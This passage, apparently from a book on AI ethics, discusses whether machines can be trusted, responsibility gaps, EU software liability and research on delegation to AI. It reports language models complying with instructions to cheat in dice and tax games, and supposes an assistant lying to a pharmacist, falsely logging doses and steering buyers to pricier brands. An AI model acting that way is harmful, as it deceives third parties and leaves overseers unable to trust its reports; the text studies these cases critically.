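Suppose the medicine assistant has missed no doses, passed the right questions to the pharmacist, and respected every refusal the daughter staged. She now has good reason to rely on it. Many philosophers would say she still can't trust it, however much more evidence she collects, because a machine isn't the kind of thing anyone can trust.

Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

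1. Trust is reliance plus a further factor.
2. That factor is goodwill, a commitment to do the job, or being answerable for a failure.
3. Machines have no goodwill, make no commitments and answer for nothing.
4. So people can rely on machines but cannot trust them.

The first premise is standard among philosophers who write about trust between people. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, also starts from the view that trust is reliance plus some "extra factor". The other two premises are more controversial.

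### Betrayal and disappointment

The usual way to tell trust from reliance is to ask what reaction to a failure would be fitting. The philosopher Annette Baier wrote in 1986 that "trusting can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). People rely on alarm clocks, and a broken one disappoints them without betraying them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* gives a similar example from Katherine Hawley, in which a shelf gives way under a vase. The owner may be upset, but it would be odd to feel betrayed by the shelf.

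People can also rely on each other without trust. Baier's example is Immanuel Kant, who took his daily walk so punctually that his neighbours could plan around it. If he had stayed in bed one day, he would have inconvenienced them but not betrayed them. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) takes another example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. If they know this, they can rely on him while the sanctions last. He could disappoint them but not betray them, because they never trusted him.

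The test has exceptions. Parents sometimes lend the car to a teenager they half expect to misuse it, hoping the gesture will make him more responsible. Philosophers call this therapeutic trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if he does misuse the car, his parents are more likely to feel disappointed than betrayed.

Machines make the test harder to apply. Ryan discusses Herman Tavani's story about a driverless car whose robot chauffeur, Johnny, will not drive through a red light when Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down, but accepts that it would be unfair to call this betrayal because Johnny's programming left it no alternative. Ryan concludes that Tavani had misplaced his trust and that the machine could only disappoint him. But Baier's own phrase includes being "at least let down", as Tavani says he would feel.

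A sceptic will say that Tavani's feeling wasn't fitting. That may be right, but it depends on a prior view about what machines are. Anyone who thinks a robot can make a commitment will find the feeling more reasonable. The test is therefore a good way to show what people mean by trust, but it can't settle whether a machine can be trusted.

### What the further factor might be

For Baier, trust differs from mere reliance because trusting someone means relying on her to act out of goodwill, rather than out of fear, selfishness or indifferent habit. Relying on goodwill isn't enough for trust, because a confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill without trusting her. Karen Jones added in 1996 that the trusted person must be favourably moved by the thought that someone is counting on her.

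Jones later gave up this account. Defining goodwill as friendly feeling is too narrow, since people trust strangers who feel nothing in particular for them, but if the term covers every decent motive, it becomes, in her words, "a meaningless catchall".

Hawley drops motives and distinguishes trust from reliance by commitment. Suppose a colleague always brings too much lunch because he misjudges quantities, and you eat what he leaves. You rely on him, but he has promised you nothing, so you can't complain if he finishes his food one day. If you had arranged to share lunch and he turned up without any, you could reasonably expect an apology. Hawley's account also explains distrust, which is believing that someone has a commitment and not relying on him to meet it. The colleague who just brings too much food deserves neither trust nor distrust, because he has made no commitment to share it.

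Ryan, who opposes calling AI trustworthy, sorts theories of trust into three kinds. All three require the trustor to have confidence in the trustee, to think it competent, and to be vulnerable to what it does.

- **Rational accounts** treat trust as a prediction, and the trustee's motives don't matter. Ryan accepts that AI meets this standard but argues that the standard describes only reliance. It would imply, for instance, that the sexist employer's staff can trust him.
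- **Affective accounts** require goodwill. Ryan argues that AI can't have any, because a system that feels nothing can't care about the person depending on it.
- **Normative accounts** require the trustee to do what it ought to do, and to be a fit subject of blame if it doesn't. Ryan argues that AI can't be responsible in this way, and that treating it as if it could would let its makers escape responsibility.

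He supports the first point with an observation from Onora O'Neill. Competent people who share the same evidence tend to agree about how reliable someone is but may still differ about whether to trust that person. Former enemies, for example, sign peace treaties even though each has broken agreements before. This suggests that trust can go beyond the evidence. But it gives little support for trusting a pill dispenser, since the daughter has no reason to want an attitude that goes beyond her evidence about it.

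Ryan was criticising the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which published ethics guidelines for "trustworthy AI" in 2019. One of the group's members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes this charge from the claim that AI is untrustworthy. A malicious person is untrustworthy, but we can still sensibly ask whether to trust him. Metzinger objects that this question doesn't apply to machines, just as we can't sensibly ask what colour a number is. If he is right, it makes no sense to call the medicine assistant either trustworthy or untrustworthy.

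### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

People say they trust ladders, phone batteries and satnavs. A sceptic can dismiss this as metaphor, but Zanotti and colleagues point out that everyday speech treats "trust" and "rely on" as nearly interchangeable, so that someone can trust his bathroom scales and rely on his cardiologist. This usage makes it hard to claim that trust in machines is obvious nonsense, though trust and reliance may still be worth distinguishing.

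In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen agrees that trust is more than reliance, but he argues that the difference lies in the attitude of the person who trusts rather than in what they trust. A climber relies on her rope whether or not she worries about it. She trusts it, in Nguyen's sense, once she has stopped asking whether it will hold. She accepts at once that it will, and she tends to dismiss the question if it comes up. On this account, she can trust the rope, or the ground she walks on, even though neither can have goodwill toward her.

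Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, defend a similar account for medical AI. As Zanotti and colleagues describe it, a doctor begins by relying on the system while updating her beliefs about how well it performs. She trusts it once she stops gathering information and simply relies on it.

These accounts conflict with Baier's even about trust in people. On Nguyen's account, Kant's neighbours trust him as soon as they stop wondering whether he will appear, but Baier thinks they only rely on him. Conversely, a father may believe in his son's good intentions, lend him the car and still check that he has arrived. Baier could call that trust, but on Nguyen's account it isn't, because the father still wonders whether his son has arrived.

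Nguyen's supporters also have an answer to the test of betrayal. People often break trust without betraying anyone, as when a student misses an appointment and her tutor is merely annoyed. A violinist whose bow snaps in the middle of a concert, meanwhile, feels something worse than disappointment. On their account, both cases involve the shock of losing something one had stopped questioning. This explains the shock but not resentment, which makes sense only towards someone who could have acted otherwise.

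An unquestioning attitude changes what a delegator notices. When the daughter stops opening the assistant's log, she saves an hour a week but loses her best chance of spotting an error. Nguyen is surely right that nobody could live without taking most things for granted in this way. But his account describes what she does when she stops checking, and she still needs evidence to decide whether to stop.

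### Obligations that come from a function

Other philosophers still hold that a trustee ought to do something, but look for an "ought" that doesn't depend on goodwill. In his account of medical AI, also from 2022, Philip Nickel says that people trust a system when they give it discretion over something they value and expect both that it will serve its purpose and that it should. This closely fits open delegation, where a daughter gives the assistant discretion by telling it to call the nurse "if she seems to need one." If a system fails, Nickel blames its designers.

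In *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp argue that an AI is trustworthy if it meets the obligations that come from its function. Such obligations don't require intentions. A heart has none, but it ought to pump blood and is failing if it doesn't. Kelp and Simion (2025) have since defended the account against four commentators.

A sceptic can reply that this is the wrong kind of "ought". A heart ought to pump in the sense that it malfunctions if it stops. A colleague who agreed to bring lunch ought to bring it because they owe it to someone in particular, and only this kind of "ought" seems to give anyone grounds for complaint.

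It also matters who decides what the function is. If it is whatever the designers intended, an assistant that a pharmacy chain built to favour expensive brands meets its obligations when it overcharges the mother. A defender of the account could appeal instead to the function the chain advertised to the household. That is a better answer, but it makes the assistant's obligation depend on what people at the company told their customers, and the sceptic never denied that those people can have commitments.

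### Could a machine have what trust requires?

Jones's 1996 paper is a main source for the view that trust requires goodwill, but she doesn't exclude machines in principle. She wrote, "Machinery can be relied on, but only agents, natural or artificial, can be trusted." The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents this passage as limiting trust to people, but the passage includes artificial agents, and Jones says that firms and government bodies count as having wills. She doesn't claim that any existing machine is an agent of the right kind. The third premise therefore needs its own argument.

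In *Intentional machines*, Starke and colleagues (2022) defend trust in medical AI against the view that machines can only be relied on. They separate the claim that people cannot trust AI from the claim that they should not, since trusting it might be possible but dangerous. Zanotti and colleagues report that Starke's group still holds that only something with intentions can be trusted, but uses a weaker notion of intention that an artificial system could satisfy.

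The medicine assistant supports this view better than a program that only classifies X-rays. The choice-first version changes what it does if the mother explains about the funeral, and its supplier may have published the principles it is meant to follow. When it tells her, "I'll ring the nurse if you miss two doses," she may plan her week around that. On Hawley's account, we need to ask whether the assistant has made a commitment or the company has made one through it, but we don't need to ask about the assistant's feelings.

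Ryan answers that a system can produce the right response while nothing matters to it. He limits his argument to narrow AI, which he defines as AI designed and used for specific or limited tasks, because in 2020 he thought general AI too speculative to discuss. That definition fits a tumour detector better than an agent that can shop, write software and discuss blood thinners. But having more abilities doesn't show that anything matters to the agent, so this part of his argument doesn't depend on the technology of 2020.

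The view that a trustee must be able to feel has a different weakness: it implies that nobody can trust a company, because companies don't feel anything either. Ryan allows for trust in organisations and describes two ways to understand it. An organisation may have commitments of its own, in which case a trustee doesn't need feelings, or trusting a company may just mean trusting the people in it. Sceptics who want to rule out machines but not companies would do better to base their case on answerability. A company can apologise, pay compensation and change its practices, whereas the assistant can generate an apology but loses nothing by doing so.

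The philosopher Pepijn Al (2023), in *(E)-Trust and Its Function*, gives a reason for holding machines to the standard of trust between people. Critics had objected that the sceptical argument takes its requirements from that kind of trust, although people also trust animals and institutions, and that it ignores the trust some users feel. Drawing on work by Jones and Thomas Simpson, Al replies that the function of trust and trustworthiness is to help people overcome their vulnerabilities. Trust can do this only if it makes a difference to the trustee. He says animals and institutions could respond to being trusted but narrow AI systems can't, so people should trust those who can respond to trust and take responsibility for it.

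When the daughter tells her mother's neighbour, "I'm counting on you," the neighbour may set an alarm. Saying it to a pill dispenser changes nothing. An assistant built on a language model falls somewhere between the two, because what people say to it affects what it does. The supplier could test this by telling the assistant, in half of a set of trial conversations, that the patient lives alone and has nobody else to ask. If the assistant checked its answers more carefully in those conversations, openly depending on it would make the patient a little safer, which is the function Al assigns to trust.

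He could reply that the assistant was only reacting to words and still couldn't take responsibility. The daughter might also find the result alarming, because although a good neighbour may make a special effort for people who depend on her, an assistant is faulty if it checks drug doses properly only when someone mentions living alone.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

Most sceptics accept that people can trust those who make and run a machine. In Ryan's example, someone who buys from eBay relies on the website to process the payment, and trusts the company and its staff to deal fairly with fraud. On this view, "I trust the assistant" is shorthand for "I trust its supplier and rely on the software".

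Jeff Buechner and Herman Tavani would extend trust to the software as well. They observe that people trust whole settings, such as a hospital or a city, without knowing the individuals who work there. Since this trust already extends over a network, they argue, it can cover the artificial agents in that network too. Ryan replies that even in a complicated network, people trust some parts and only rely on others. If an algorithm at eBay harms a customer, the people who failed to prevent the harm, not the algorithm, have broken her trust.

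Caltagirone, Conover and colleagues discuss the European Union's AI Act in *On the Relationship Between Interpersonal Trust and Technological Reliability*. They accept that trust originally belongs to relations between people, but they extend it to AI, both by analogy and because people still play a fundamental role in the network that an AI system is part of. They think regulations should define trustworthy AI to cover the system itself and all the people and organisations that build it or produce the information it uses.

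This is a sensible way to write a law, but it means the daughter would need to trust the developer of the model, the pharmacy chain that adapted it, the firm that made the dispenser and whoever maintains the drug database. Small doubts about each would add up.

Trusting a machine's makers is also not enough reason to trust the machine. When OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, a customer could have been right to trust the company's account of its tests even if trusting the model would have been a mistake. She needs separate evidence that the makers mean well and that the machine does what they intend.

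### Which concept of trust would be better?

Both sides can describe the daughter and the assistant accurately and still disagree about what counts as trust. Some philosophers therefore treat the dispute as a problem in conceptual engineering, the practice of asking which concept people ought to use and what they need it for. Astronomers faced a similar choice in 2006, when they redefined "planet" in a way that excluded Pluto.

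A useful concept of trust should distinguish trust from reliance, explain why trusting can be rational, how it helps people cooperate and how they feel when it fails, and leave room for distrust. A narrow concept, limited to agents who can have goodwill or commitments, works well for dealings between people because it separates the neighbour who keeps her word from the one who happens to be at home. A wide concept like Nguyen's works better for tools because it separates using a satnav now and then from being unable to find one's way without it. If everybody picked one concept and used it consistently, neither would have a clear advantage.

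In practice people confuse trust with reliance. The daughter might say that she trusts the assistant, meaning that it has a good record, and then assume without noticing that it will look out for her mother in situations nobody has tested. Ryan and Al both worry about such slips, partly because they suit companies that want to shift some of the blame onto their products. In *Before and beyond trust*, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues similarly argue that trust is at best an ineffective basis for the relationship between the public and medical AI, and at worst an inappropriate one.

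One remedy is to stop calling machines "trustworthy". Another is to keep the word and teach people that a "trustworthy" machine may not care about them. The second may be difficult, since people tend to keep their old associations with a familiar word even after its official definition changes.

Giving up the word "trust" for machines also means giving up "distrust". A critic can then only decline to rely on a machine, and if she calls it untrustworthy, the manufacturer can reply that she has made a category mistake. But people often have to use systems that they don't understand, run by large companies whose aims differ from theirs, and they may need a way to say that a system is worse than unreliable. Public distrust can also put pressure on designers by showing that customers expect a product to treat them properly as well as to function.

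The medicine assistant that favours expensive brands shows why the difference between trust and reliance matters. It is highly reliable, so the complaint can't be that it is unreliable. Sceptics can say that the pharmacy chain is untrustworthy, which is right if the chain intended the bias but less convincing if the bias came from training and nobody intended it. If an assistant had learned to record doses it never released, the family would have good reason to suspect everything it reported, even if everyone at the company was honest. The family could call this a fault in its priorities instead of saying they distrust it, but they would still have to watch it much as they would watch a dishonest carer.

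Several recent proposals try to keep the word "trust" for machines while giving up the comparison with people. Zanotti and colleagues would use "trustworthy AI" to refer to the ethically important features of how people design and use a system, and would treat trust in AI as a separate notion that shares a conceptual core with trust between people. Donati, in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, argues that we should neither dismiss trust in autonomous agents as misplaced nor apply accounts of "genuine" trust to them.

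Ferrario (2026), in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treats trust as a property of reliance that comes in degrees, rather than as reliance plus something else. On his account, anyone who relies on a system trusts it to some extent. Other things being equal, she trusts it more the less she monitors it and the more she expects to gain from relying on it.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses AI to help decide whether an X-ray shows COVID-19. Like his colleagues, Bob follows the system when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. But he also rereads the documentation, interrupts other doctors to ask for second opinions, and has a data engineer build him a special interface. He gets the same results as his colleagues with much more time and effort, and Ferrario would say that he trusts the system less than they do. Even if the hospital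 requires some checks, Bob's trust can still grow as he becomes more confident. High trust is good only when it is based on the system's real capabilities.

Researchers can measure this kind of trust without asking whether a machine has goodwill, which is a considerable advantage. But the definition gives some odd results. A daughter who knows that the assistant skips doses, and uses it because no carer is available, would count as trusting it slightly, though it seems more natural to say she doesn't trust it at all. And if two families had the same assistant, were equally confident in it and checked it in the same way, the family with more to gain would count as trusting it more, though the difference seems to be in how much they need it.

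### What the dispute changes for a delegator

None of these theories changes the chance that the assistant will skip a dose. Whether the daughter follows Baier or Nguyen, she would need the same trial period, the same test by a pharmacist and the same staged refusals. Her threshold for delegating, say 0.9, would also stay the same. Durán and Pozzi discuss what makes a system reliable separately from the "extra factor", and a delegator can likewise judge whether a system is reliable without considering the extra factor.

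The dispute does affect how much the daughter can leave unsaid. If the neighbour comes to count the tablets and finds the heating off, she will probably do something about it without being asked. Her goodwill gives the daughter some reason to expect decent behaviour in situations neither of them has thought about. If the sceptics are right, the assistant's politeness gives her no such reason, so she has to put more into the instructions, test more situations and keep checking for longer than she would with a kind neighbour with the same record. Someone who thinks a machine can have commitments still has to find out how far this one's commitments extend.

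It also affects what the daughter can do after a failure. A neighbour who forgets to come may be ashamed, and a short conversation may be enough to prevent it from happening again. Telling the assistant that it has let the family down might change its next reply, but she has no reason to think this will fix the fault. She should complain to the supplier, who can change the software.

Finally, she should be careful with the phrase "trustworthy AI" on a product. The European guidelines use it for a set of requirements, including human oversight, technical robustness, privacy and transparency. These are all worth having, but they don't amount to goodwill towards her mother. She can ask the supplier which requirements it has tested, and how. Under all of these theories, people can trust or distrust a supplier, and the supplier's answer will help her decide which to do.

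## Responsibility and duty when the agent is a machine

After an overnight update, the medicine assistant misreads a label and stops releasing the mother's blood thinner. Nobody notices the first three missed doses, and then she has a stroke.

If a paid carer forgot to give a woman her tablets, her family could blame him and expect an apology, and his employer might discipline him, because he had a duty to look after her and had perhaps promised to. These ideas presuppose someone who could have acted differently and who can understand the complaint. Each applies only partly to a machine assistant that makes the same mistake.

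### What is left of duty, blame and apology

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable care not to harm people who depend on what one does. It requires a standard of conduct and someone bound to meet it. The family can still judge the assistant by that standard, asking whether a careful carer would have queried an unfamiliar label, but the duty falls on people. The supplier should have tested the update, and the daughter has some duty too, because she, not her mother, chose the assistant.

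The assistant had told the mother it would ring the nurse if she missed two doses. A promise gives its recipient a claim on someone and the power to waive that claim. She can waive hers by telling the assistant not to ring the nurse this week, and it will comply. But if she hasn't waived it and the assistant fails to ring, her claim has to be against the company that let its product make such statements.

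Blaming someone involves tracing a harm to them and judging that they took too little care. If a software assistant misses a patient's doses after an update, engineers can trace the harm to the update, but only a person, such as a manager who skipped a test, can sensibly be judged careless. Similarly, a person who apologises admits a wrong and commits to doing better. If the assistant generates the sentence "I'm sorry I missed your tablet", the patient learns at most that the software has registered the error. The message could do harm if it leads the patient to think someone has dealt with the error.

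As for punishment, the philosopher James Moor suggests in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) that people could hold a robot causally responsible and then repair or reprogram it. Repair can prevent a repeat better than punishment does, because a corrected update can reach every household, while dismissing one forgetful carer does nothing about the others. But repairing the robot doesn't acknowledge that anyone wronged the mother.

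### Can a machine be a moral agent?

Moor thinks machines can be ethical agents in weaker senses than people are. An ethical impact agent is anything whose actions have ethical consequences, intended or not, even a digital watch that helps its owner get to appointments on time. An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, like a cash machine that checks the balance and limits withdrawals. An explicit ethical agent can process ethical information about many situations and find a reasonable answer when principles conflict. A full ethical agent, such as a normal adult, also has consciousness, intentionality and free will.

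A pill dispenser on a timer is an ethical impact agent. It becomes an implicit ethical agent if its designers make it refuse to release two doses within an hour. The choice-first assistant weighed the mother's reasons for skipping her water tablet against the risk, so it could count as an explicit ethical agent, a type Moor still considered futuristic in 2009.

Moor proposed testing a machine's competence to make decisions in a given area by asking it to justify them. If its justifications were as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers, that would be evidence of competence. This now looks like a weak test, because in experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, people who read language models' explanations were still poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Moor also separated competence from permission. A robot might be competent to choose a woman's next meal, but she could still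 reasonably want to choose it herself.

In 2004 the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders proposed that an artificial agent can be a source of moral action without being responsible for it. In their view, a moral agent needs neither free will nor mental states. People set a threshold for its observable behaviour, and the agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil to the extent that they violate it. Floridi and Sanders compare such agents to search-and-rescue dogs, which do good without being responsible for it. Similarly, if the threshold for an assistant is that a nurse must be told whenever a patient misses a blood thinner, an assistant that fails to tell one does evil but isn't responsible for it.

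This lets people judge what a machine did before they know whether any person was at fault. Critics object that calling an action morally wrong normally means that whoever did it should answer for it, and that without this meaning, "evil" seems to mean no more than "harmful". Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that Moor's weaker ethical agents are not agents at all. The critics seem to be right in the mother's case, because telling the family that "the assistant did evil" adds no information to telling them that "the assistant had a dangerous fault".

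### The responsibility gap

If the machine can't be responsible, it seems some person must be. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that with learning machines there may be no such person.

Matthias starts from the traditional view that the manufacturer or operator is responsible for what a machine does. This is fair only if they can foresee and control its behaviour, as a carer can when she sets a timer. Both are harder when the machine learns. A programmer who writes out every step can work out what the program will do, but someone who trains a neural network supplies examples, and may find it hard to predict what the network will learn from them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* summarises the argument, the less people can directly control a technology or intervene in it, the less we can reasonably hold them responsible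 for it. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot bridge.

Someone can be responsible for an error even if nobody could have predicted it. The supplier could easily have predicted that some update would misread some label, even if it couldn't have predicted this particular case. It could have tested the update on old prescriptions first or added an alarm for missed blood thinners. Similarly, a hospital can't predict which nurse will make a mistake on which night, but its managers are still responsible if there is no second check.

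That reply doesn't cover a kind of failure nobody could have anticipated, or a supplier that took every reasonable precaution. Philosophers have offered at least three ways to find someone responsible even then.

One option is to share the responsibility. Suppose the developer changed how its model reads abbreviations, the pharmacy shortened the names on its labels, and the daughter turned off an alert that kept waking her mother. Each change was harmless alone, but together they stopped the tablets. In *Faultless responsibility*, Floridi considers harms like this, which arise from networks of people and programs. By default, he would assign full moral responsibility to every agent in the network that causally contributed, whatever it intended. This gives everyone a reason to watch for dangerous combinations, but it seems harsh to hold the daughter as responsible as the developer for a combination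 she had no way of knowing about. The rule is more convincing for deciding who must help put things right than for deciding who deserves blame.

Another way to settle who is responsible for a machine's actions is for someone to accept responsibility in advance. On this view, a machine has no right to act freely, so a user who lets it act for her lends it her own right and remains answerable for the result. This is reasonable if she understands what she is agreeing to. A daughter who clicked through forty pages of terms to get a medication dispenser working has not meaningfully agreed to answer for a stroke caused by a dosing error.

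Responsibility can also come with a role. A head pharmacist answers for mistakes on her shift even if someone else made them. A supplier could similarly appoint someone to answer for every update, with the power to stop a release so that they can prevent mistakes and not only take the blame for them.

These replies can ensure that someone explains what happened, compensates the family and prevents a repeat. They can't make an innocent person guilty, so if everyone took reasonable care, Matthias is right that nobody deserves blame. This can also happen without learning machines, as when a careful doctor prescribes a drug with a side effect nobody knew about. The conclusion is less alarming than it sounds, because the family can still get most of what it needs.

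### How the law treats faulty software

Product liability law already provides compensation without blame. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) extends it to software, whether on a device or in the cloud, and counts providers of AI systems as manufacturers. Member states must turn the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. The mother would have to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless.

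A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider the needs of its intended users. A long list of warnings doesn't make a defective product safe, and a contract can't exclude liability to the injured person.

Several of the rules bear directly on Matthias's argument. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. Manufacturers can usually escape liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the product went on sale, but not if it comes from software or updates under their control, as it does here. If technical complexity makes it too hard for the mother to prove the defect or its cause, she need only show that it is likely, and the manufacturer then has to rebut the presumption. She doesn't have to explain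 how the AI works. When several companies are liable for the same damage, she can claim all of it from any one of them.

The directive still leaves gaps:

- **Undiscoverable defects.** A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that even the most advanced knowledge available could not have revealed the defect. This restores part of Matthias's gap. Member states can depart from the rule, and Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Finland will continue to exclude the defence while Germany keeps it, with an exception for genetic engineering products.
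- **Other kinds of harm.** The European Union covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of private data. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination don't trigger liability by themselves. The mother could claim for her stroke, but she would need some other law if the assistant had overcharged her or sent her records to an insurer. A missed dose that did her no harm would give her no claim.
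- **Bad advice.** The directive covers AI systems but excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. It doesn't state which category a wrong answer about painkillers belongs to, so courts may have to decide.

The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive but withdrew it in 2025. *The EU's Approach to AI Liability* (Micallef Grimaud, 2026) explains that national law therefore still governs liability outside the harmonised rules.

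The new regime also depends on national legislation. Less than four months before the deadline, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states had finished theirs: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. On 4 December, Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that Ireland had not yet published a draft, though its government expected to meet the deadline. The rules don't apply to products already on the market when they take effect. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) reports that in Britain, the Law Commission is consulting on a similar change until January 2027.

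### How delegating changes the delegator

Liability law mainly covers harm that products cause to people. But a person can also use a machine to do something she would be ashamed to do herself.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a die-rolling game. Participants saw ten rolls and earned the number reported for each in cents, so they could earn more by overreporting. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or instructed a machine in one of three ways. In the second, with 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the table gives their results.

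| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest, in both studies |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose a set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by people's dislike of seeing themselves as dishonest. Turning a dial towards profit lets them cheat without having to tell the machine to lie.

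The size of the last drop is hard to interpret. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a person who set it at random had a 14 per cent chance of choosing it. The main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of these categories, and when they changed the dial's labels. But random settings would also raise the reported numbers, so these checks don't fully remove the doubt. The fall from 95 to 75 per cent is less open to this objection because those participants had to write the false reports into the rules.

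In the next experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and participants didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more often than they asked humans. Across this dice game and a similar game about tax, human agents carried out roughly 25 to 40 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, even though refusing cost them money, while language models carried out roughly 60 to 95 per cent. In the dice game, three of the four models still mostly complied with these instructions after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting rolls, added at the end of the user's instructions, worked best to prevent cheating.

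The models, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now several generations old, so their compliance rates are poor evidence of how often current models would comply. The table's results don't have this problem because those machines were simple algorithms. However, those results come from Americans recruited online, who could earn at most 60 cents from the rolls.

Other experiments suggest that delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* found that people were about as considerate towards others when someone had chosen to delegate a decision to a language model as when the model had taken over at random. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better with delegation in a game where a group has to avert a shared loss. It also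 describes an earlier experiment in which people sharing out money tended to pick the human agents who would give the least away, so people use human delegates in this way too.

*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which people choose AI agents to deal with others on their behalf. In this model, an agent that makes people cooperate more at first can eventually make cooperative preferences rarer, which reduces the demand for such agents. Nobody has yet observed this effect.

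The findings of Köbis and colleagues matter most for open delegation, because the delegator never has to name the method. Suppose the mother wants more sleeping tablets than her doctor allows. The daughter would never ring the pharmacist and claim that the last box was lost, but she might tell the assistant to "sort out the sleeping tablets". If the assistant then tells that lie, the daughter gets the tablets without having lied herself. She is still partly responsible, especially if she kept the instruction vague to avoid knowing how the assistant would get them.

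Köbis and colleagues advise against interfaces that make it easy to claim ignorance of how a machine will interpret an instruction. They also recommend always letting people choose not to delegate, which 74 per cent of participants in the language experiments said they would prefer in future. The medicine assistant's supplier could show the daughter each unusual message to the pharmacist before it goes out. She would then have to read the lie and approve or delete it.

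## Why people's trust often fails to match the machine

Suppose the daughter overtrusts the medicine assistant, thinking it has a 92 per cent chance of doing a job properly when its real chance is 80 per cent. As before, a success is worth 10, a failure −40 and doing the job herself 5, so her threshold for delegating is 90 per cent. She therefore delegates the job, which is worth 0 on average, when doing it herself would have been worth 5. If the real chance is 95 per cent and she puts it at 85, she undertrusts the assistant. She does the job herself, although delegating it would have been worth 7.5 on average.

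Her trust doesn't have to be exact. If the assistant is right 95 per cent of the time and she estimates 99, she would make the same decision, though she might stop checking too soon. But her trust does have to match the assistant's accuracy on each task. If it gets 99.9 per cent of refills and 80 per cent of drug questions right, and she expects about 90 per cent of each, her estimate is almost exactly right on average. But she spends her evenings checking refills that are nearly always right and lets her mother act on bad advice.

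### How people judge what they cannot see

Nobody can observe trustworthiness directly, so people infer it from whatever evidence they have. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes this process in the Trustworthiness Assessment Model, which is adapted from theories of how people judge personality. For example, someone who meets a talkative man in colourful clothes may conclude that he is an extravert, and may be wrong.

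The process starts with the trustor's standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a list of requirements. The daughter's list might include giving the right dose, accepting refusals and keeping her mother's records private. The assistant's actual trustworthiness is how well it meets these requirements. She judges this from cues such as its answers, its manual or a certificate. She ticks the requirements she thinks it meets, crosses out those she thinks it fails, and leaves blank any she can't judge. The marked list is the assistant's perceived trustworthiness.

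To complete the list correctly, she needs cues that are both relevant and available. She may trust the assistant because it comes from a famous pharmacy chain, but a well-known logo is weak evidence that it handles blood thinners correctly. A human-like voice can mislead her in the same way. How often the assistant gives wrong doses to people with weak kidneys would be a relevant cue, but the supplier has never published the figure.

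Even an available cue is useless if she doesn't notice it. The supplier may have announced that an update changed how the assistant reads labels, but put the notice behind a link in a menu she never opens. She also has to interpret the cues she notices correctly. If the assistant got the name of a vitamin wrong in its first week, she may still trust it less because of that error after a year of correct doses. Schlicker and colleagues cite research in which people gave early errors more weight than later ones. Other studies they cite suggest that a few personal experiences influence lay people more than the results of large-scale tests do.

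The logo, the missing figure and the unread notice could all make the daughter trust the assistant too much, while the mistake with the vitamin makes her trust it too little. These causes also need different remedies. Publishing the error rate for kidney patients won't help her if the supplier puts it in the same menu as the unread notice.

Many cues come from other people rather than from the system. A certificate or a neighbour's recommendation saves the daughter from testing everything herself, but it reflects the standards of whoever gave it. A manager at the pharmacy chain might call the assistant trustworthy because it cuts costs. Information can also be lost before it reaches her. If the designers give a certification body only an overall accuracy score, the certificate can't show her how well the assistant works for kidney patients. Some cues are deliberately false, like the emissions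 data in the Volkswagen scandal.

One part of the model is poorly suited to care. Schlicker and colleagues define actual trustworthiness relative to the trustor's own standards, so a system becomes more trustworthy if the trustor lowers them. This is reasonable for someone who expected perfection. But if the daughter stops caring whether the assistant accepts refusals, the assistant doesn't deserve any more trust with her mother's tablets. Her list should include her mother's requirements as well as her own.

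We need experiments to learn which errors people make most often and whether they usually trust too much or too little, because the model doesn't predict either. Experiments have found both too much trust and too little.

### Following a machine too readily

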